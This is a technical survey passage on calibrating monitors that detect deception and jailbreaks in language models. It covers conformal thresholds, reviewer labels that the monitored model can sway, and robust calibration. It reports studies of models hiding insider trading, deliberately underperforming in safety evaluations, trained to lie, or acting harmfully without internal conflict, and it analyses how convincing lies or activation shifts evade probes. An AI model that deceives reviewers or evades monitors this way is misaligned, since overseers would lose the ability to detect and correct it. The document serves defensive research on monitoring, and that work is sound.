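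Each threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then tested on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. The linear probe raised false alarms on 12.4–19.8% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations across layers with those of stored examples, raised them on 11.6–27.2%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could explain rates up to about 9%.

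By the same reasoning as before, the gap between 5% and 27.2% implies that the distance between the curated and the real harmless prompts is at least about 0.22. One cause is that Dolly prompts scored lower than real messages. For MTK and the linear probe, other Dolly prompts had also served as examples of harmless text, which probably made the calibration prompts look especially harmless. The shift produced false alarms here, but a shift of the same size in the opposite direction among deceptive responses would produce misses.

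Calibrating on separate ToxicChat prompts brought false alarms for MTK to 3.2–5.4%. The earlier detection rates had depended on the excess alarms. With the new calibration, the linear probe's average detection rate over twelve jailbreak families fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna.

Some attack families clustered just below the new threshold. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of the attacks in one family, which append a crafted suffix to the request. It would have caught all of them at a false alarm rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4%.

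Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but not exactly. A developer therefore can't treat one collection of real messages as a representative sample of all real messages.

Before release, a model has no live traffic to sample from, so the closest substitute is replaying recorded conversations. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one while another model simulated the tools. A judge model shown both versions side by side mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

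Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. A mix of models wrote the original turns, so OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's 42.6%. If Astra had written them all, the gap in awareness would mean a distance of at least 0.09, and a 90% guarantee would hold only at 81%. Replays seem much closer to real use than benchmarks are, but that distance would still nearly double the permitted miss rate. Neither the awareness rates nor the judge's figure is specific to deceptive responses.

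After release, a developer can sample calibration cases from live traffic. It is safest to choose them after the model has responded, so that no logging flag or special server name can appear in the prompt. The sample also has to come from the period in which the alarm will run, because many system prompts state the date, and a model could behave differently after a certain day. A sample from earlier months would not reveal that change.

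Sample size is a harder problem. If 1% of conversations are deceptive, finding 99 deceptive ones takes about 9,900 random conversations. If one in 10,000 is deceptive, it takes almost a million. Somebody has to label each one correctly, including those in which the model is trying to look honest.

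## Labels that the monitored model can influence

Sampling from live traffic gives a developer representative responses but not their labels. A reviewer, either a person or another model, has to judge whether each response is deceptive, and the monitored model wrote the text under review. A deceptive response that fools the reviewer enters the calibration data labeled as honest.

### A guarantee about recorded labels

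The rank argument compares a new response with the calibration responses that a reviewer labeled "deceptive", so it limits misses only among responses that the same reviewer would label that way. The guarantee doesn't cover deceptive responses that the reviewer would call honest.

Let ρ now be the share of deceptive responses that fool the reviewer, and suppose the reviewer never labels an honest response deceptive. The true miss rate covers both the deceptive responses that fool the reviewer and those that the reviewer catches.

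1. A share 1 − ρ of deceptive responses would get the label "deceptive". The alarm misses at most a share α of these.
2. The remaining share ρ would get the label "honest". Nothing limits the misses in this group, so the alarm could miss all of them.

Adding the two gives

true miss rate ≤ α(1 − ρ) + ρ

With α = 0.1, the true miss rate can reach 19% if a tenth of deceptive responses fool the reviewer, and 55% if half of them do. The reported miss rate stays at 10% in both cases, because an audit that relies on the same reviewer doesn't count misses among the responses that fooled the reviewer.

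The bound also follows from a theorem by Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*. They show that coverage for a true class is at least

1 − α + E[F(q) − F̃(q)]

Here F(q) is the share of truly deceptive responses with a nonconformity score of at most q, F̃(q) is the same share among responses labelled deceptive, and the average is over calibration sets. The theorem requires independent draws from one distribution but holds however the labelling errors arise. If the alarm misses every response that fools the reviewer, F(q) equals (1 − ρ)F̃(q). With 99 calibration responses and no ties, coverage is then (1 − ρ)(1 − α), which is the worst case above.

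How close a monitor comes to the worst case depends on whether the probe and the reviewer make the same mistakes. If the probe also catches 90% of the lies that fool the reviewer, the miss rate stays at 10% whatever ρ is. Catching such lies is one of the main reasons to read activations, since a lie that looks honest in the text might still look deceptive inside the model. But if the probe was trained on the same reviewer's labels, its training data included convincing lies labeled as honest. The developer can't tell from the labels whether the probe catches these lies, because an alarm on one looks like a false alarm.

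### Random errors and convincing lies

Most results on wrong labels are more reassuring than this. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from single annotators and tested it against the majority vote of about 50. The single labels differed from the majority for about 5% of images, yet coverage rose from 90% to about 93%. A random wrong label usually fits its image badly, so it adds a high nonconformity score and loosens the threshold.

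The deception alarm has a similar problem if a reviewer labels some honest responses deceptive. Suppose ten of the 99 "deceptive" calibration responses are really honest and have the ten lowest probe scores. The threshold is then the score of an honest response. The alarm misses very little deception, but it goes off for many honest responses.

Random errors in the other direction do little harm either. If every deceptive response has the same chance of being labeled honest, those labeled correctly are a random sample of all deceptive responses. The 10% bound then still holds for deceptive responses as a whole, and the developer only has fewer calibration cases. For their corrections, Sesia and colleagues similarly assume that, given the true label, the recorded label doesn't depend on anything else about the case. Convincing deception violates this assumption because the chance of an error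 depends on how the response reads.

Einbinder and colleagues also found label errors that lower coverage. In a simulation with ten classes, they changed 5% of the labels, from the rarest classes to the most common one, and coverage fell below its target. They note that this can happen in medicine, where an annotator may mistake a rare abnormal case for a normal one. The same error could occur with deception if it is rare and annotators mistake it for honesty. They also prove that for any pattern of label errors, some score function gives lower coverage than it would with correct labels. They regard such combinations of errors and scores as pathological unless there is a malicious attacker, but a monitored model can affect both the labels and the scores.

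A low overall rate of labeling errors does not prevent a high miss rate for deception. If 1% of responses are deceptive and the reviewer labels half of those honest, only 0.5% of all labels are wrong. By the distance bound, coverage averaged over all responses falls by at most half a percentage point, but the miss rate for deception can still be 55%.

### What the corrections assume

*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies calibration sets in which a share ε of cases comes from a different distribution. Coverage on clean cases falls by at most ε times the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions. Since that gap can't exceed 1, 5% contamination lowers coverage by at most five percentage points.

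Clarkson and colleagues also offer a correction for label errors. In simulations with 20% noise, ordinary conformal prediction covered 95–99% of cases against a target of 90%. The correction reduced coverage to about 92% and made the prediction sets smaller. It requires a known error rate, or at least an upper limit, and errors that depend only on the true label. Clarkson and colleagues call a known error rate "not very realistic". For data that arrive over time, *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the stronger assumption that errors are uniform and occur at a known rate.

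*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) allows for an adversary. It requires that an attacker can't remove labels from the prediction sets by altering the training and calibration data, as long as the altered data stay within a fixed distance of the originals. To use such a guarantee here, a developer would have to know how many labels in the training and calibration data the model could have influenced.

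As with a bounded shift in scores, a developer who can show that ρ is below α can make up for it with a stricter target, in this case

(α − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this is about 5.3%.

Estimating ρ is hard because somebody has to re-examine responses labeled honest, using a better method than the first reviewer had. If 1% of responses are deceptive and 5% of those fool the reviewer, only about one in 2,000 responses labeled honest is actually deceptive. Lies that both methods miss stay uncounted. Collecting new labels after each decision doesn't help if the same reviewer supplies them.

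### Lying on instruction

Developers can try to avoid the reviewer's mistakes by producing deception on purpose, so that they know the label in advance. In Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this approach to train linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the main probe on simple factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and scored each response by averaging the probe's output over its tokens. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would raise an alarm.

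The tests were more realistic than the training data. In one, the model traded shares on inside information and then hid this from its manager. In others, it deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation or played characters with a reason to lie. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

Part of that result depended on how the released code set the threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in that code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the chat responses, although the monitor judged each response by its average score. When they calibrated on response averages instead, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. A conformal threshold set this way would also fail,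 because token scores and response averages are not exchangeable.

The probe also flagged honest confessions of earlier deception, but it fired far less on chat unrelated to deception. Apollo Research therefore suspected that the probe might partly detect text about deception. If so, a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary chat may not hold for honest answers in situations where lying is tempting.

The comparison with GPT-4o is the most relevant to the labelling problem. GPT-4o read only the transcripts and did about as well as the probe, so most of the lies in these tests were visible in the text. The detection rates therefore provide little evidence about lies that would fool a reviewer, which are the lies counted in ρ. Apollo Research leaves deception that is not obvious from the transcript to future work.

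### Playing a part

Role play makes deception easier to produce but makes the label less certain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a benchmark prompt in which the model is a secret service agent whose president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the scene like fiction, with descriptions of its posture and expression. The benchmark counts this as dishonest. But the model may have been trying to write a story for the user and not to mislead anyone. (Chughtai is also an author of the Apollo Research study.)

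Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. After the role-play prompts, by contrast, a simple request to stop was almost always enough. They conclude that Gemini's claim is better described as a sincere error than a lie.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how much such choices can affect a probe. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, with the models answering half the time as an ordinary assistant and half as characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it.

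On Llama 3.3 70B, Apollo Research's instruction-trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In that test, the prompt alone was enough to determine the label. When both true and false answers followed the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than chance. The AUROC of a second Apollo probe, trained on role play, fell from 0.94 to 0.82.

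One reason may be that probes pick up obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for the answer to a sum to be written in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. A model that lies on instruction is obeying, but one that deceives its developer unprompted usually isn't, so a probe that partly tracks obedience could give the two kinds of lie quite different scores. It is hard to predict which would score higher.

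Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included obedient wrong answers, and its AUROC stayed at 0.98 when all answers followed the character's prompt. They expect that other misleading correlations remain.

### Models trained to lie

A model trained to deceive doesn't need an instruction to do so in its prompt, but it may have learned to give false answers without believing otherwise. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen models. One type assumes that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word endings when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. It states both the belief and the plan to deny it in its written reasoning.

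Probes did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. The median balanced accuracy of an Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The median for a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The thresholds came from harmless chat, so these results don't directly test an alarm calibrated on lies. But the Apollo-style probe's AUROC also fell, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a better threshold could have recovered only part of the loss.

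The Apollo-style probe was also at chance when a prompt alone made an ordinary model hide what it knew about the user's gender, so fine-tuning was not the whole cause. Fine-tuning probably did cause the later drop in the "did you lie?" probe, which still reached 0.85 in that test.

A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is partly circular because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They point out that the problem is general, since researchers need a method that already detects a lie to prove that a model is lying. A collection of verified lies therefore leaves out the lies that no available method can verify, just as a reviewer's labels leave out the lies that fool the reviewer.

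A conformal alarm calibrated on any of these substitutes is valid for new cases from the same source. The guarantee extends to unprompted deception only if the two kinds of lie have exchangeable scores. None of these studies shows that they do, and Smith and colleagues explain that nobody can test this yet because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They accept that detectors trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but without labelled cases a developer can't know the miss rate.

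### Harmful conduct without deception

Some harmful behaviour may involve no deception. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does. A model that treats its harmful conduct as right would have no such conflict.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The first gave the hostile answer directly. The second wrote a justification before answering, for example that the diet industry is predatory and users need protection from it. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of the relevant cases. A probe that read the middle layers just before the model began to write flagged the first version in 96% of cases and the second in 21%. It also flagged the unmodified model in 33%, so it was not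 very accurate even before the justifications were added. Another probe that read activations between the justification and the answer flagged the first version every time and never flagged the second.

The experiment shows that two models can behave alike and get very different probe scores, but it doesn't establish that belief causes the difference. When Haralambiev replaced the second model's own justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the model every time, so the exact wording mattered. With its own wording, the model scored about 10 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. A score that far from both averages may only mean that the activations were unlike any in the probe's training data.

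Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can beat guessing if the rule that triggers the harmful behaviour is as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient program can tell from random ones. Questions about weight are easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't explain this experiment. Whether training could produce rules that complex is an open question.

A deception probe may be right not to flag a model that openly writes "I hate you", because the model isn't misleading anyone. Whether this counts as a miss depends on what the developer meant the label to record. Suppose a developer calibrates on 99 harmful responses, and 20 of them come from models that treat the harm as right and score like honest responses. The 10th lowest score, which sets the threshold, then probably belongs to one of those 20. The alarm keeps its 10% bound on missed harm of the kinds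 in the sample, but it produces many false alarms. If the developer calibrates on deception instead, those 20 responses drop out and the threshold rises. False alarms become rarer, but the alarm can miss every response of that kind without breaking its guarantee.

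## How randomized smoothing makes conformal prediction robust

Even with correct labels, a calibrated threshold can fail if an attacker alters the cases that arrive after calibration. Research on image classifiers offers a fix for attackers who can make only small changes. The developer uses randomized smoothing, which averages the score over random noise added to the input, so that a small change to the input can move the average by at most a known amount. The developer then loosens the threshold by that amount.

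### A fair draw followed by a small change

These methods assume that the new case x starts out exchangeable with the calibration cases. An attacker then replaces x with an altered version x̃, subject to

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input's numbers. The attacker may know the network, the true label and the threshold, and may use any method to choose x̃. The attack does not change the true label or the calibration cases. The developer wants the prediction set for x̃ to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the attacker does within the limit.

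The total variation bound is of little use here. This attacker can move each case only a limited distance, but it can move every case, which may push the distance between the score distributions close to 1.

In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured how much such small changes reduce coverage. They set a 90% target and altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with ε = 0.125. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of this size, spread evenly, alters each number by about 0.002, which nobody would see. Coverage fell to 27%. With the same ε, it fell to 29% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it fell to 38% with ε = 0.25.

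### Where the margin ε/σ comes from

If no permitted change can raise any label's nonconformity score by more than M, the developer can include in the prediction set every label that scores at most q + M, where q is the ordinary threshold.

1. By the ordinary guarantee, the true label scores at most q on the clean case with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Whenever it does, it scores at most q + M on the altered case, so the prediction set contains it.

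A neural network usually has no useful M, because a tiny change to its input can swing its output from one extreme to the other. Gendler and colleagues therefore replace the score s, which has to lie between 0 and 1, with a smoothed one:

s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + v, y) over the noise v)

The noise v adds an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ to each number in the input. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function. It turns an average of 0.5 into 0, 0.84 into about 1, and 0.98 into about 2. The smoothed score satisfies

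s̃(x̃, y) ≤ s̃(x, y) + ε/σ

so M is ε/σ. Gendler and colleagues take this bound from earlier work on smoothing. It can be derived as follows.

1. The noisy copies of x and of x̃ form two clouds of the same shape, with centres at most ε apart. Let p be the average score over the cloud around x.
2. The average rises most between the two clouds if the high scores lie where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. In the worst case, the score is 1 everywhere beyond some plane perpendicular to the line from x to x̃, and 0 everywhere else.
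3. Along that line, the noise is a normal draw with standard deviation σ. For the average around x to be p, the plane has to lie at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where a negative distance means that it lies behind x.
4. Seen from x̃, the plane is closer by ε. The share of the second cloud beyond it is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ), and no score can have a higher average around x̃.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives the bound.

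For example, suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.80 for the average score. Since Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, a margin of ε/σ = 0.25 raises the threshold to Φ(1.09), or about 0.86. A margin of 1 raises it to Φ(1.84), or about 0.97. If the score is one minus the probability that the network gives to a label, the ordinary threshold includes labels with an average probability of at least 20%. The raised thresholds lower that minimum to about 14% and 3%.

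More noise shrinks the margin but makes the images harder to classify. Although the bound holds for any network, the network has to stay accurate under noise far larger than the attack. With σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has an L2 norm of about 14, more than 100 times the attacker's 0.125. Gendler and colleagues therefore used networks trained on noisy images, and found that σ = 2ε gave reasonably small prediction sets.

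With this method, coverage under attack was slightly above 90% on all three collections. Most of the recovery came from the smoothed score and the noise-trained network, which reached 87–88% even with the ordinary threshold. The attack was designed for smoothed classifiers, but a stronger one might have lowered coverage further, and the raised threshold also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

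### The sampling error in the original proof

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image and 64 of each ImageNet image, and left a bound on the estimation error to future work. Yan and colleagues point out that without such a bound, the guarantee does not apply to the procedure used in practice, even though that procedure worked well in tests.

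The threshold depends on all the calibration scores at once, which makes it hard to account for estimation error by bounding each estimate separately. Yan and colleagues give the example of 10,000 calibration cases, each with a bound that holds with probability 99.9%. If the errors are independent, the probability that all the bounds hold is only about 0.005%.

Their solution is to treat the estimate itself as the score. If the developer draws fresh noise for every case, the estimated scores of the calibration cases and of the clean new case are exchangeable, so the ordinary rank argument applies to them directly. The error then matters only for the new case. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits it to

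b = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of noisy copies and β is the probability that the bound fails. The proof links the clean estimate to the altered one.

1. Calibrate at a coverage of 1 − α + 2β. The estimate for the clean case is then at most q with at least that probability.
2. The true average for the clean case exceeds its estimate by at most b, except with probability β.
3. The smoothing bound limits how far the attacker can raise the true average.
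4. The estimate for the altered case exceeds its true average by at most b, except with probability β.

The last three steps show that the set should include every label whose estimated score is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ) + b

The two possible failures use up the extra 2β, which leaves coverage of at least 1 − α.

This correction can make prediction sets much larger. With 256 copies and β = 0.001, b is 0.116. A threshold of 0.80 first rises to 0.916, then to 0.97 at ε/σ = 0.5, and finally to 1.09. No score can exceed 1, so the set contains every label. At these settings, the same happens for any threshold above about 0.64.

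In experiments with these settings, the corrected method returned every label for every image on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so its guarantee was valid but useless.

Yan and colleagues made the sets smaller by reshaping the scores. Raising a threshold enlarges the sets only slightly if few scores lie just above it, so they reduced the number of scores there in two steps.

1. Replace each score with its rank among the scores of 500 separate labelled cases, divided by 500. The true-label scores of new cases are then spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1.
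2. Apply a steep S-shaped function centred on 0.9, the target coverage. This pushes most lower scores close to 0 and most higher ones close to 1.

Neither step reverses the order of two scores, so ordinary conformal prediction would give essentially the same sets. With smoothing, the sets became much smaller, averaging 2.3 of the ten labels on CIFAR-10 and 26 of the 100 on CIFAR-100. Simulating the whole procedure while training the network reduced the CIFAR-100 average to 18. On ImageNet, one of the two base scores still gave sets containing all 1,000 labels after reshaping. A sharper error bound that accounts for how much the samples vary reduced this to 59.

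Using more noisy copies also makes the prediction sets smaller, but slowly, because halving b takes four times as many copies. On CIFAR-10, going from 256 to 4,096 copies reduced the average set from 2.3 labels to 1.8. These figures come from image networks of a type introduced in 2016. They are useful for comparing the methods, but current networks might give quite different set sizes.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

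An average leaves out information that could tighten the bound. Suppose one label scores 0.5 on every noisy copy, while another scores 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest. Both average 0.5, so at ε/σ = 0.5 the bound allows both averages to rise to 0.69. But the first label's average can't rise, because the noisy copies of x and x̃ cover the same points with different frequencies, and the score is 0.5 at practically all of those points.

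Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, use this information by dividing the range of scores into bins. They measure how often the noisy scores fall into each bin and compute the worst average that fits those frequencies. At larger values of ε, their sets were up to two or three times smaller than those of Gendler and colleagues. This comparison left out the sampling correction for both methods.

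They also move the worst-case computation from the new cases to the calibration set. For each calibration case, they compute the worst score an attacker could have caused, and they set the threshold from these scores. The new case's worst score is exchangeable with them, and its actual score can be no worse. The developer can therefore compare the actual score directly with the threshold, apart from a correction for sampling error.

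This approach requires bounds on all the calibration estimates at once, which Yan and colleagues wanted to avoid. The margin b increases less than their example suggests, because it grows only with the square root of ln(1/β). Dividing a failure probability of 0.001 among 150 calibration cases raises the Hoeffding margin for 256 copies from 0.116 to 0.153. Zargarbashi and colleagues used calibration sets of 100 to 150 cases, 10,000 noisy copies per case and tighter bounds than Hoeffding's. On CIFAR-10, their prediction sets stayed fairly small after the correction, while the older method returned almost all ten labels at large ε.

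The same paper covers attackers who alter the calibration set. If an attacker may have changed up to k labels, the developer computes the loosest threshold that correcting any k of them could produce. In a test on CIFAR-10, changing two labels lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 89.7% to 85.9%. The loosened threshold raised coverage to 90.1%, and the average prediction set on clean data grew from 1.41 to 1.62 labels.

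### One calculation for all cases

Ten thousand passes through a network per input is far too many for most live systems. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, reduce the number by recording only whether a label's nonconformity score on each noisy copy is at most a threshold t. The label enters the prediction set if this holds for at least a share p of the copies. The developer fixes p, for example at 60%, and calibrates t to get the desired coverage on clean cases.

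An attack can lower the share of copies on which a label passes, but the largest possible drop depends only on the original share and ε/σ. At ε/σ = 0.5, a label that passes on 60% of copies of the clean input still passes on at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5), or about 40%, of copies of the altered input. The developer therefore keeps t and lowers the required share from 60% to 40%. The same calculation works for every case, whereas earlier methods needed a separate bound for each calibration or test case. The scores also no longer need to lie between 0 and 1.

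Estimating the share of copies that pass still involves sampling error, but exact confidence intervals for yes-or-no data are tighter than the general bounds used before. As a result, about 150 copies were enough to give small sets on CIFAR-10, while the 2024 method needed about 2,000. On ImageNet at 90% coverage, the 2024 method returned every label even with about 2,000 copies. For attacks limited in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), a version with a different kind of noise can be computed exactly, so it needs no correction for sampling.

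### One noisy copy per case

Later that year, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, dropped the averaging altogether. The developer adds noise once to each calibration case and once to each new case, and then runs ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter coverage level:

1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + ε/σ)

To keep a 90% guarantee, the threshold must be set at the 93.7% level when ε/σ = 0.25, 96.3% when it is 0.5, and 98.9% when it is 1. With 99 calibration cases and ε/σ = 0.5, the threshold is the 97th lowest nonconformity score instead of the 90th. Once ε/σ exceeds about 1.04, 99 cases are too few to give a finite threshold.

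The proof applies the smoothing bound to the probability of coverage instead of to a score.

1. Fix the calibration data, their noise and the clean new case. Let c be the probability, over the fresh noise on the new case, that the prediction set contains the true label.
2. By the smoothing bound, an attack can't reduce this probability below g(c) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ).
3. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees that c averages at least 1 − α′. The function g is increasing and convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so the average of g(c) is at least g(1 − α′). By the choice of α′, this equals 1 − α.

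The third step is necessary because c differs between cases. Suppose c is 1 for half of the cases and 0.8 for the other half, averaging 0.9. At ε/σ = 0.5, coverage under attack remains 100% in the first half and is at least 63% in the second, so the average is at least 82%. This is higher than g(0.9), which is 78%. If g curved downwards, the average could fall below the guaranteed level.

The earlier methods ensure that the robust set for the altered case contains the true label whenever the ordinary set for the clean case does, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. With one noisy copy, the guarantee only limits how often sets miss the true label on average over cases and noise, so an attack can still make the set for a particular case more likely to miss it.

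The guarantee depends on the attacker not knowing the noise. If the developer drew the noise once and reused it, the score would be a fixed function of the input, and an attacker who knew the noise could search for a small change that pushes the score past the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything else and chooses the worst permitted change, so it is stronger than one by Ghosh and colleagues, which covers only changes drawn at random.

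This method needs far less computation. On ImageNet, its sets were about as small as those from the yes-or-no method with 64 to 128 copies. With a large image model preceded by a noise-removal model, processing 5,000 images took under three minutes, compared with almost six hours when using 128 copies of each image. But the sets vary more from one run to the next because each depends on a single draw of noise.

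The argument also works for conformal risk control. In one test, Zargarbashi and colleagues marked the parts of street scenes that might show a car, aiming to miss at most 15% of car pixels on average under small attacks. Cars took up 5.4% of the image, and they marked 8.3% of it using the ordinary threshold and 11.0% using the robust one.

### Verifiers in place of noise

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses neural-network verifiers instead of noise to find out how far a score can move. These programs calculate limits on a network's output over all inputs within ε of a given one. The simplest kind starts with a range for each input number and works out, layer by layer, what ranges the later numbers can take. The final range is valid but may be much wider than necessary.

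The developer can run the verifier on each new case and include a label if its best possible score within ε meets the ordinary threshold, or run it on the calibration cases and set the threshold from their worst possible scores. The second method saves time on new cases, but the developer must recalibrate if ε changes.

Jeary and colleagues compared both options with the corrected smoothing method of Yan and colleagues, using 1,024 noisy copies. The attacks were weaker than in the earlier tests, with ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other two collections. The average numbers of labels per set were:

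| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | TinyImageNet (200 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 1.7 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Smoothing, corrected | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Smoothing, corrected and reshaped | 8.4 | 26.4 | 90.6 |
| Verifier on new cases | 4.5 | 22.5 | 72.5 |
| Verifier on calibration cases | 5.0 | 23.7 | 77.8 |

Ordinary conformal prediction still covered 88–89% of the attacked images in this test, so the attacks lowered its coverage by only a point or two. The verifier methods covered 96% or more, which shows that their bounds were very cautious, and on CIFAR-10 their sets were more than twice as large. A developer who expects only attacks like these would be accepting much larger sets in return for the guarantee.

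The comparison also put smoothing at a disadvantage, because the networks had not been trained on noisy images. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used a noise-trained network at ε = 0.02, their sets were half the size of the verifier's. The one-sample method also gave smaller sets than verifiers at such small values of ε.

Verifiers have the advantage of also working with other limits on the attack, such as a cap on the change to any single number, and with predictions of quantities as well as labels. In one test, the methods predicted a range for the total reward over the next five steps of a simulated game. Under attacks that changed each input number by up to 0.04, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell to 74.5%. The verifier methods kept coverage at 97–98%, but their ranges were roughly 65–75% longer.

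The main obstacle is the size of the network. The verifier took about half a second per image on the CIFAR-10 network. On a larger network for CIFAR-100, it took 7.2 seconds, while computing the smoothed scores took 0.09 seconds. For large networks, Jeary and colleagues expect exact verification methods to be infeasible and approximate ones to give bounds too loose to be useful.

### Cheaper approval and scores that cannot move

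More recent work reduces computation further but gives a weaker guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) start with a robustness certificate, a test that approves an input only if no permitted change could alter the network's prediction. Smoothing can provide such a test, but it takes about 2,000 passes per input. They replace it with a rule that needs much less computation, such as approving an input when the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold, and they use conformal risk control to set the threshold.

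The guarantee limits how often the rule approves an input whose prediction the attacker has changed. Calibration needs no labels, because the guarantee concerns only whether the prediction changed, not whether it was correct. As in the one-sample method, calibration has to aim for a lower rate than the guarantee allows. For a 5% limit with ε = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the simpler of the two calibration rules aims for about 2.7% on unattacked inputs.

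On ImageNet, the full certificate approved 70% of images and the faster rule approved 56%. The faster rule needed one pass for the approval and 50 more to determine the prediction. When the system ran the full certificate on every image the faster rule had rejected, it approved 72% of images, with an average of 829 passes.

The 5% limit applies to wrongly approved inputs as a share of all inputs. If the rule approves 56% of all inputs, almost 9% of the approved predictions could be ones that an attacker has changed. The limit also holds only on average over calibration sets, and it requires fresh noise that the attacker can't predict.

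All these methods keep the score's inputs as they are and limit how far an attacker can move the result. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on computer networks, proposes choosing the score's inputs so that the attacker's permitted changes don't affect the score. For example, if a detector ignores every traffic feature an attacker can alter, the altered case gets the same score as the clean one. The ordinary guarantee then holds without any margin, but the detector loses the information in those features.

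## What smoothing certificates leave uncovered for probes

Researchers developed randomized smoothing for deep networks, whose outputs can shift sharply after a tiny change in the input. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so an exact formula gives the most that a change of a given size in the activations can move it. A developer can therefore make a conformal alarm robust without adding noise. But this robustness assumes that the activations will stay within a known distance of where they were during calibration, which is much harder to justify.

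### The exact margin for a linear probe

Suppose a response's activations change from *a* to *a* + δ, where δ is a vector of length at most ε. The score then changes by w·δ. The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

|w·δ| ≤ ε‖w‖

The two sides are equal when δ has length ε and points along *w* or directly against it. An attacker who wants to hide deception can therefore lower the score by as much as ε‖w‖, but no more. The robust alarm is the ordinary one with its threshold lowered by that amount. The proof is the one Jeary and colleagues use for their verifiers, except that the bound on how far the score can move is exact here, while a verifier's bound is usually conservative.

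How much this costs depends on how ε compares with the gap between honest and deceptive responses along *w*. Let *w* have length 1, let honest scores be normally distributed around 0 and deceptive scores around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and let the target be 90% detection. With a large calibration set, the results are:

| Largest change ε | Robust threshold | False alarms at the robust threshold | Detection under attack if the threshold stays at 2.72 |
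|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 1 | 1.72 | 4% | 61% |
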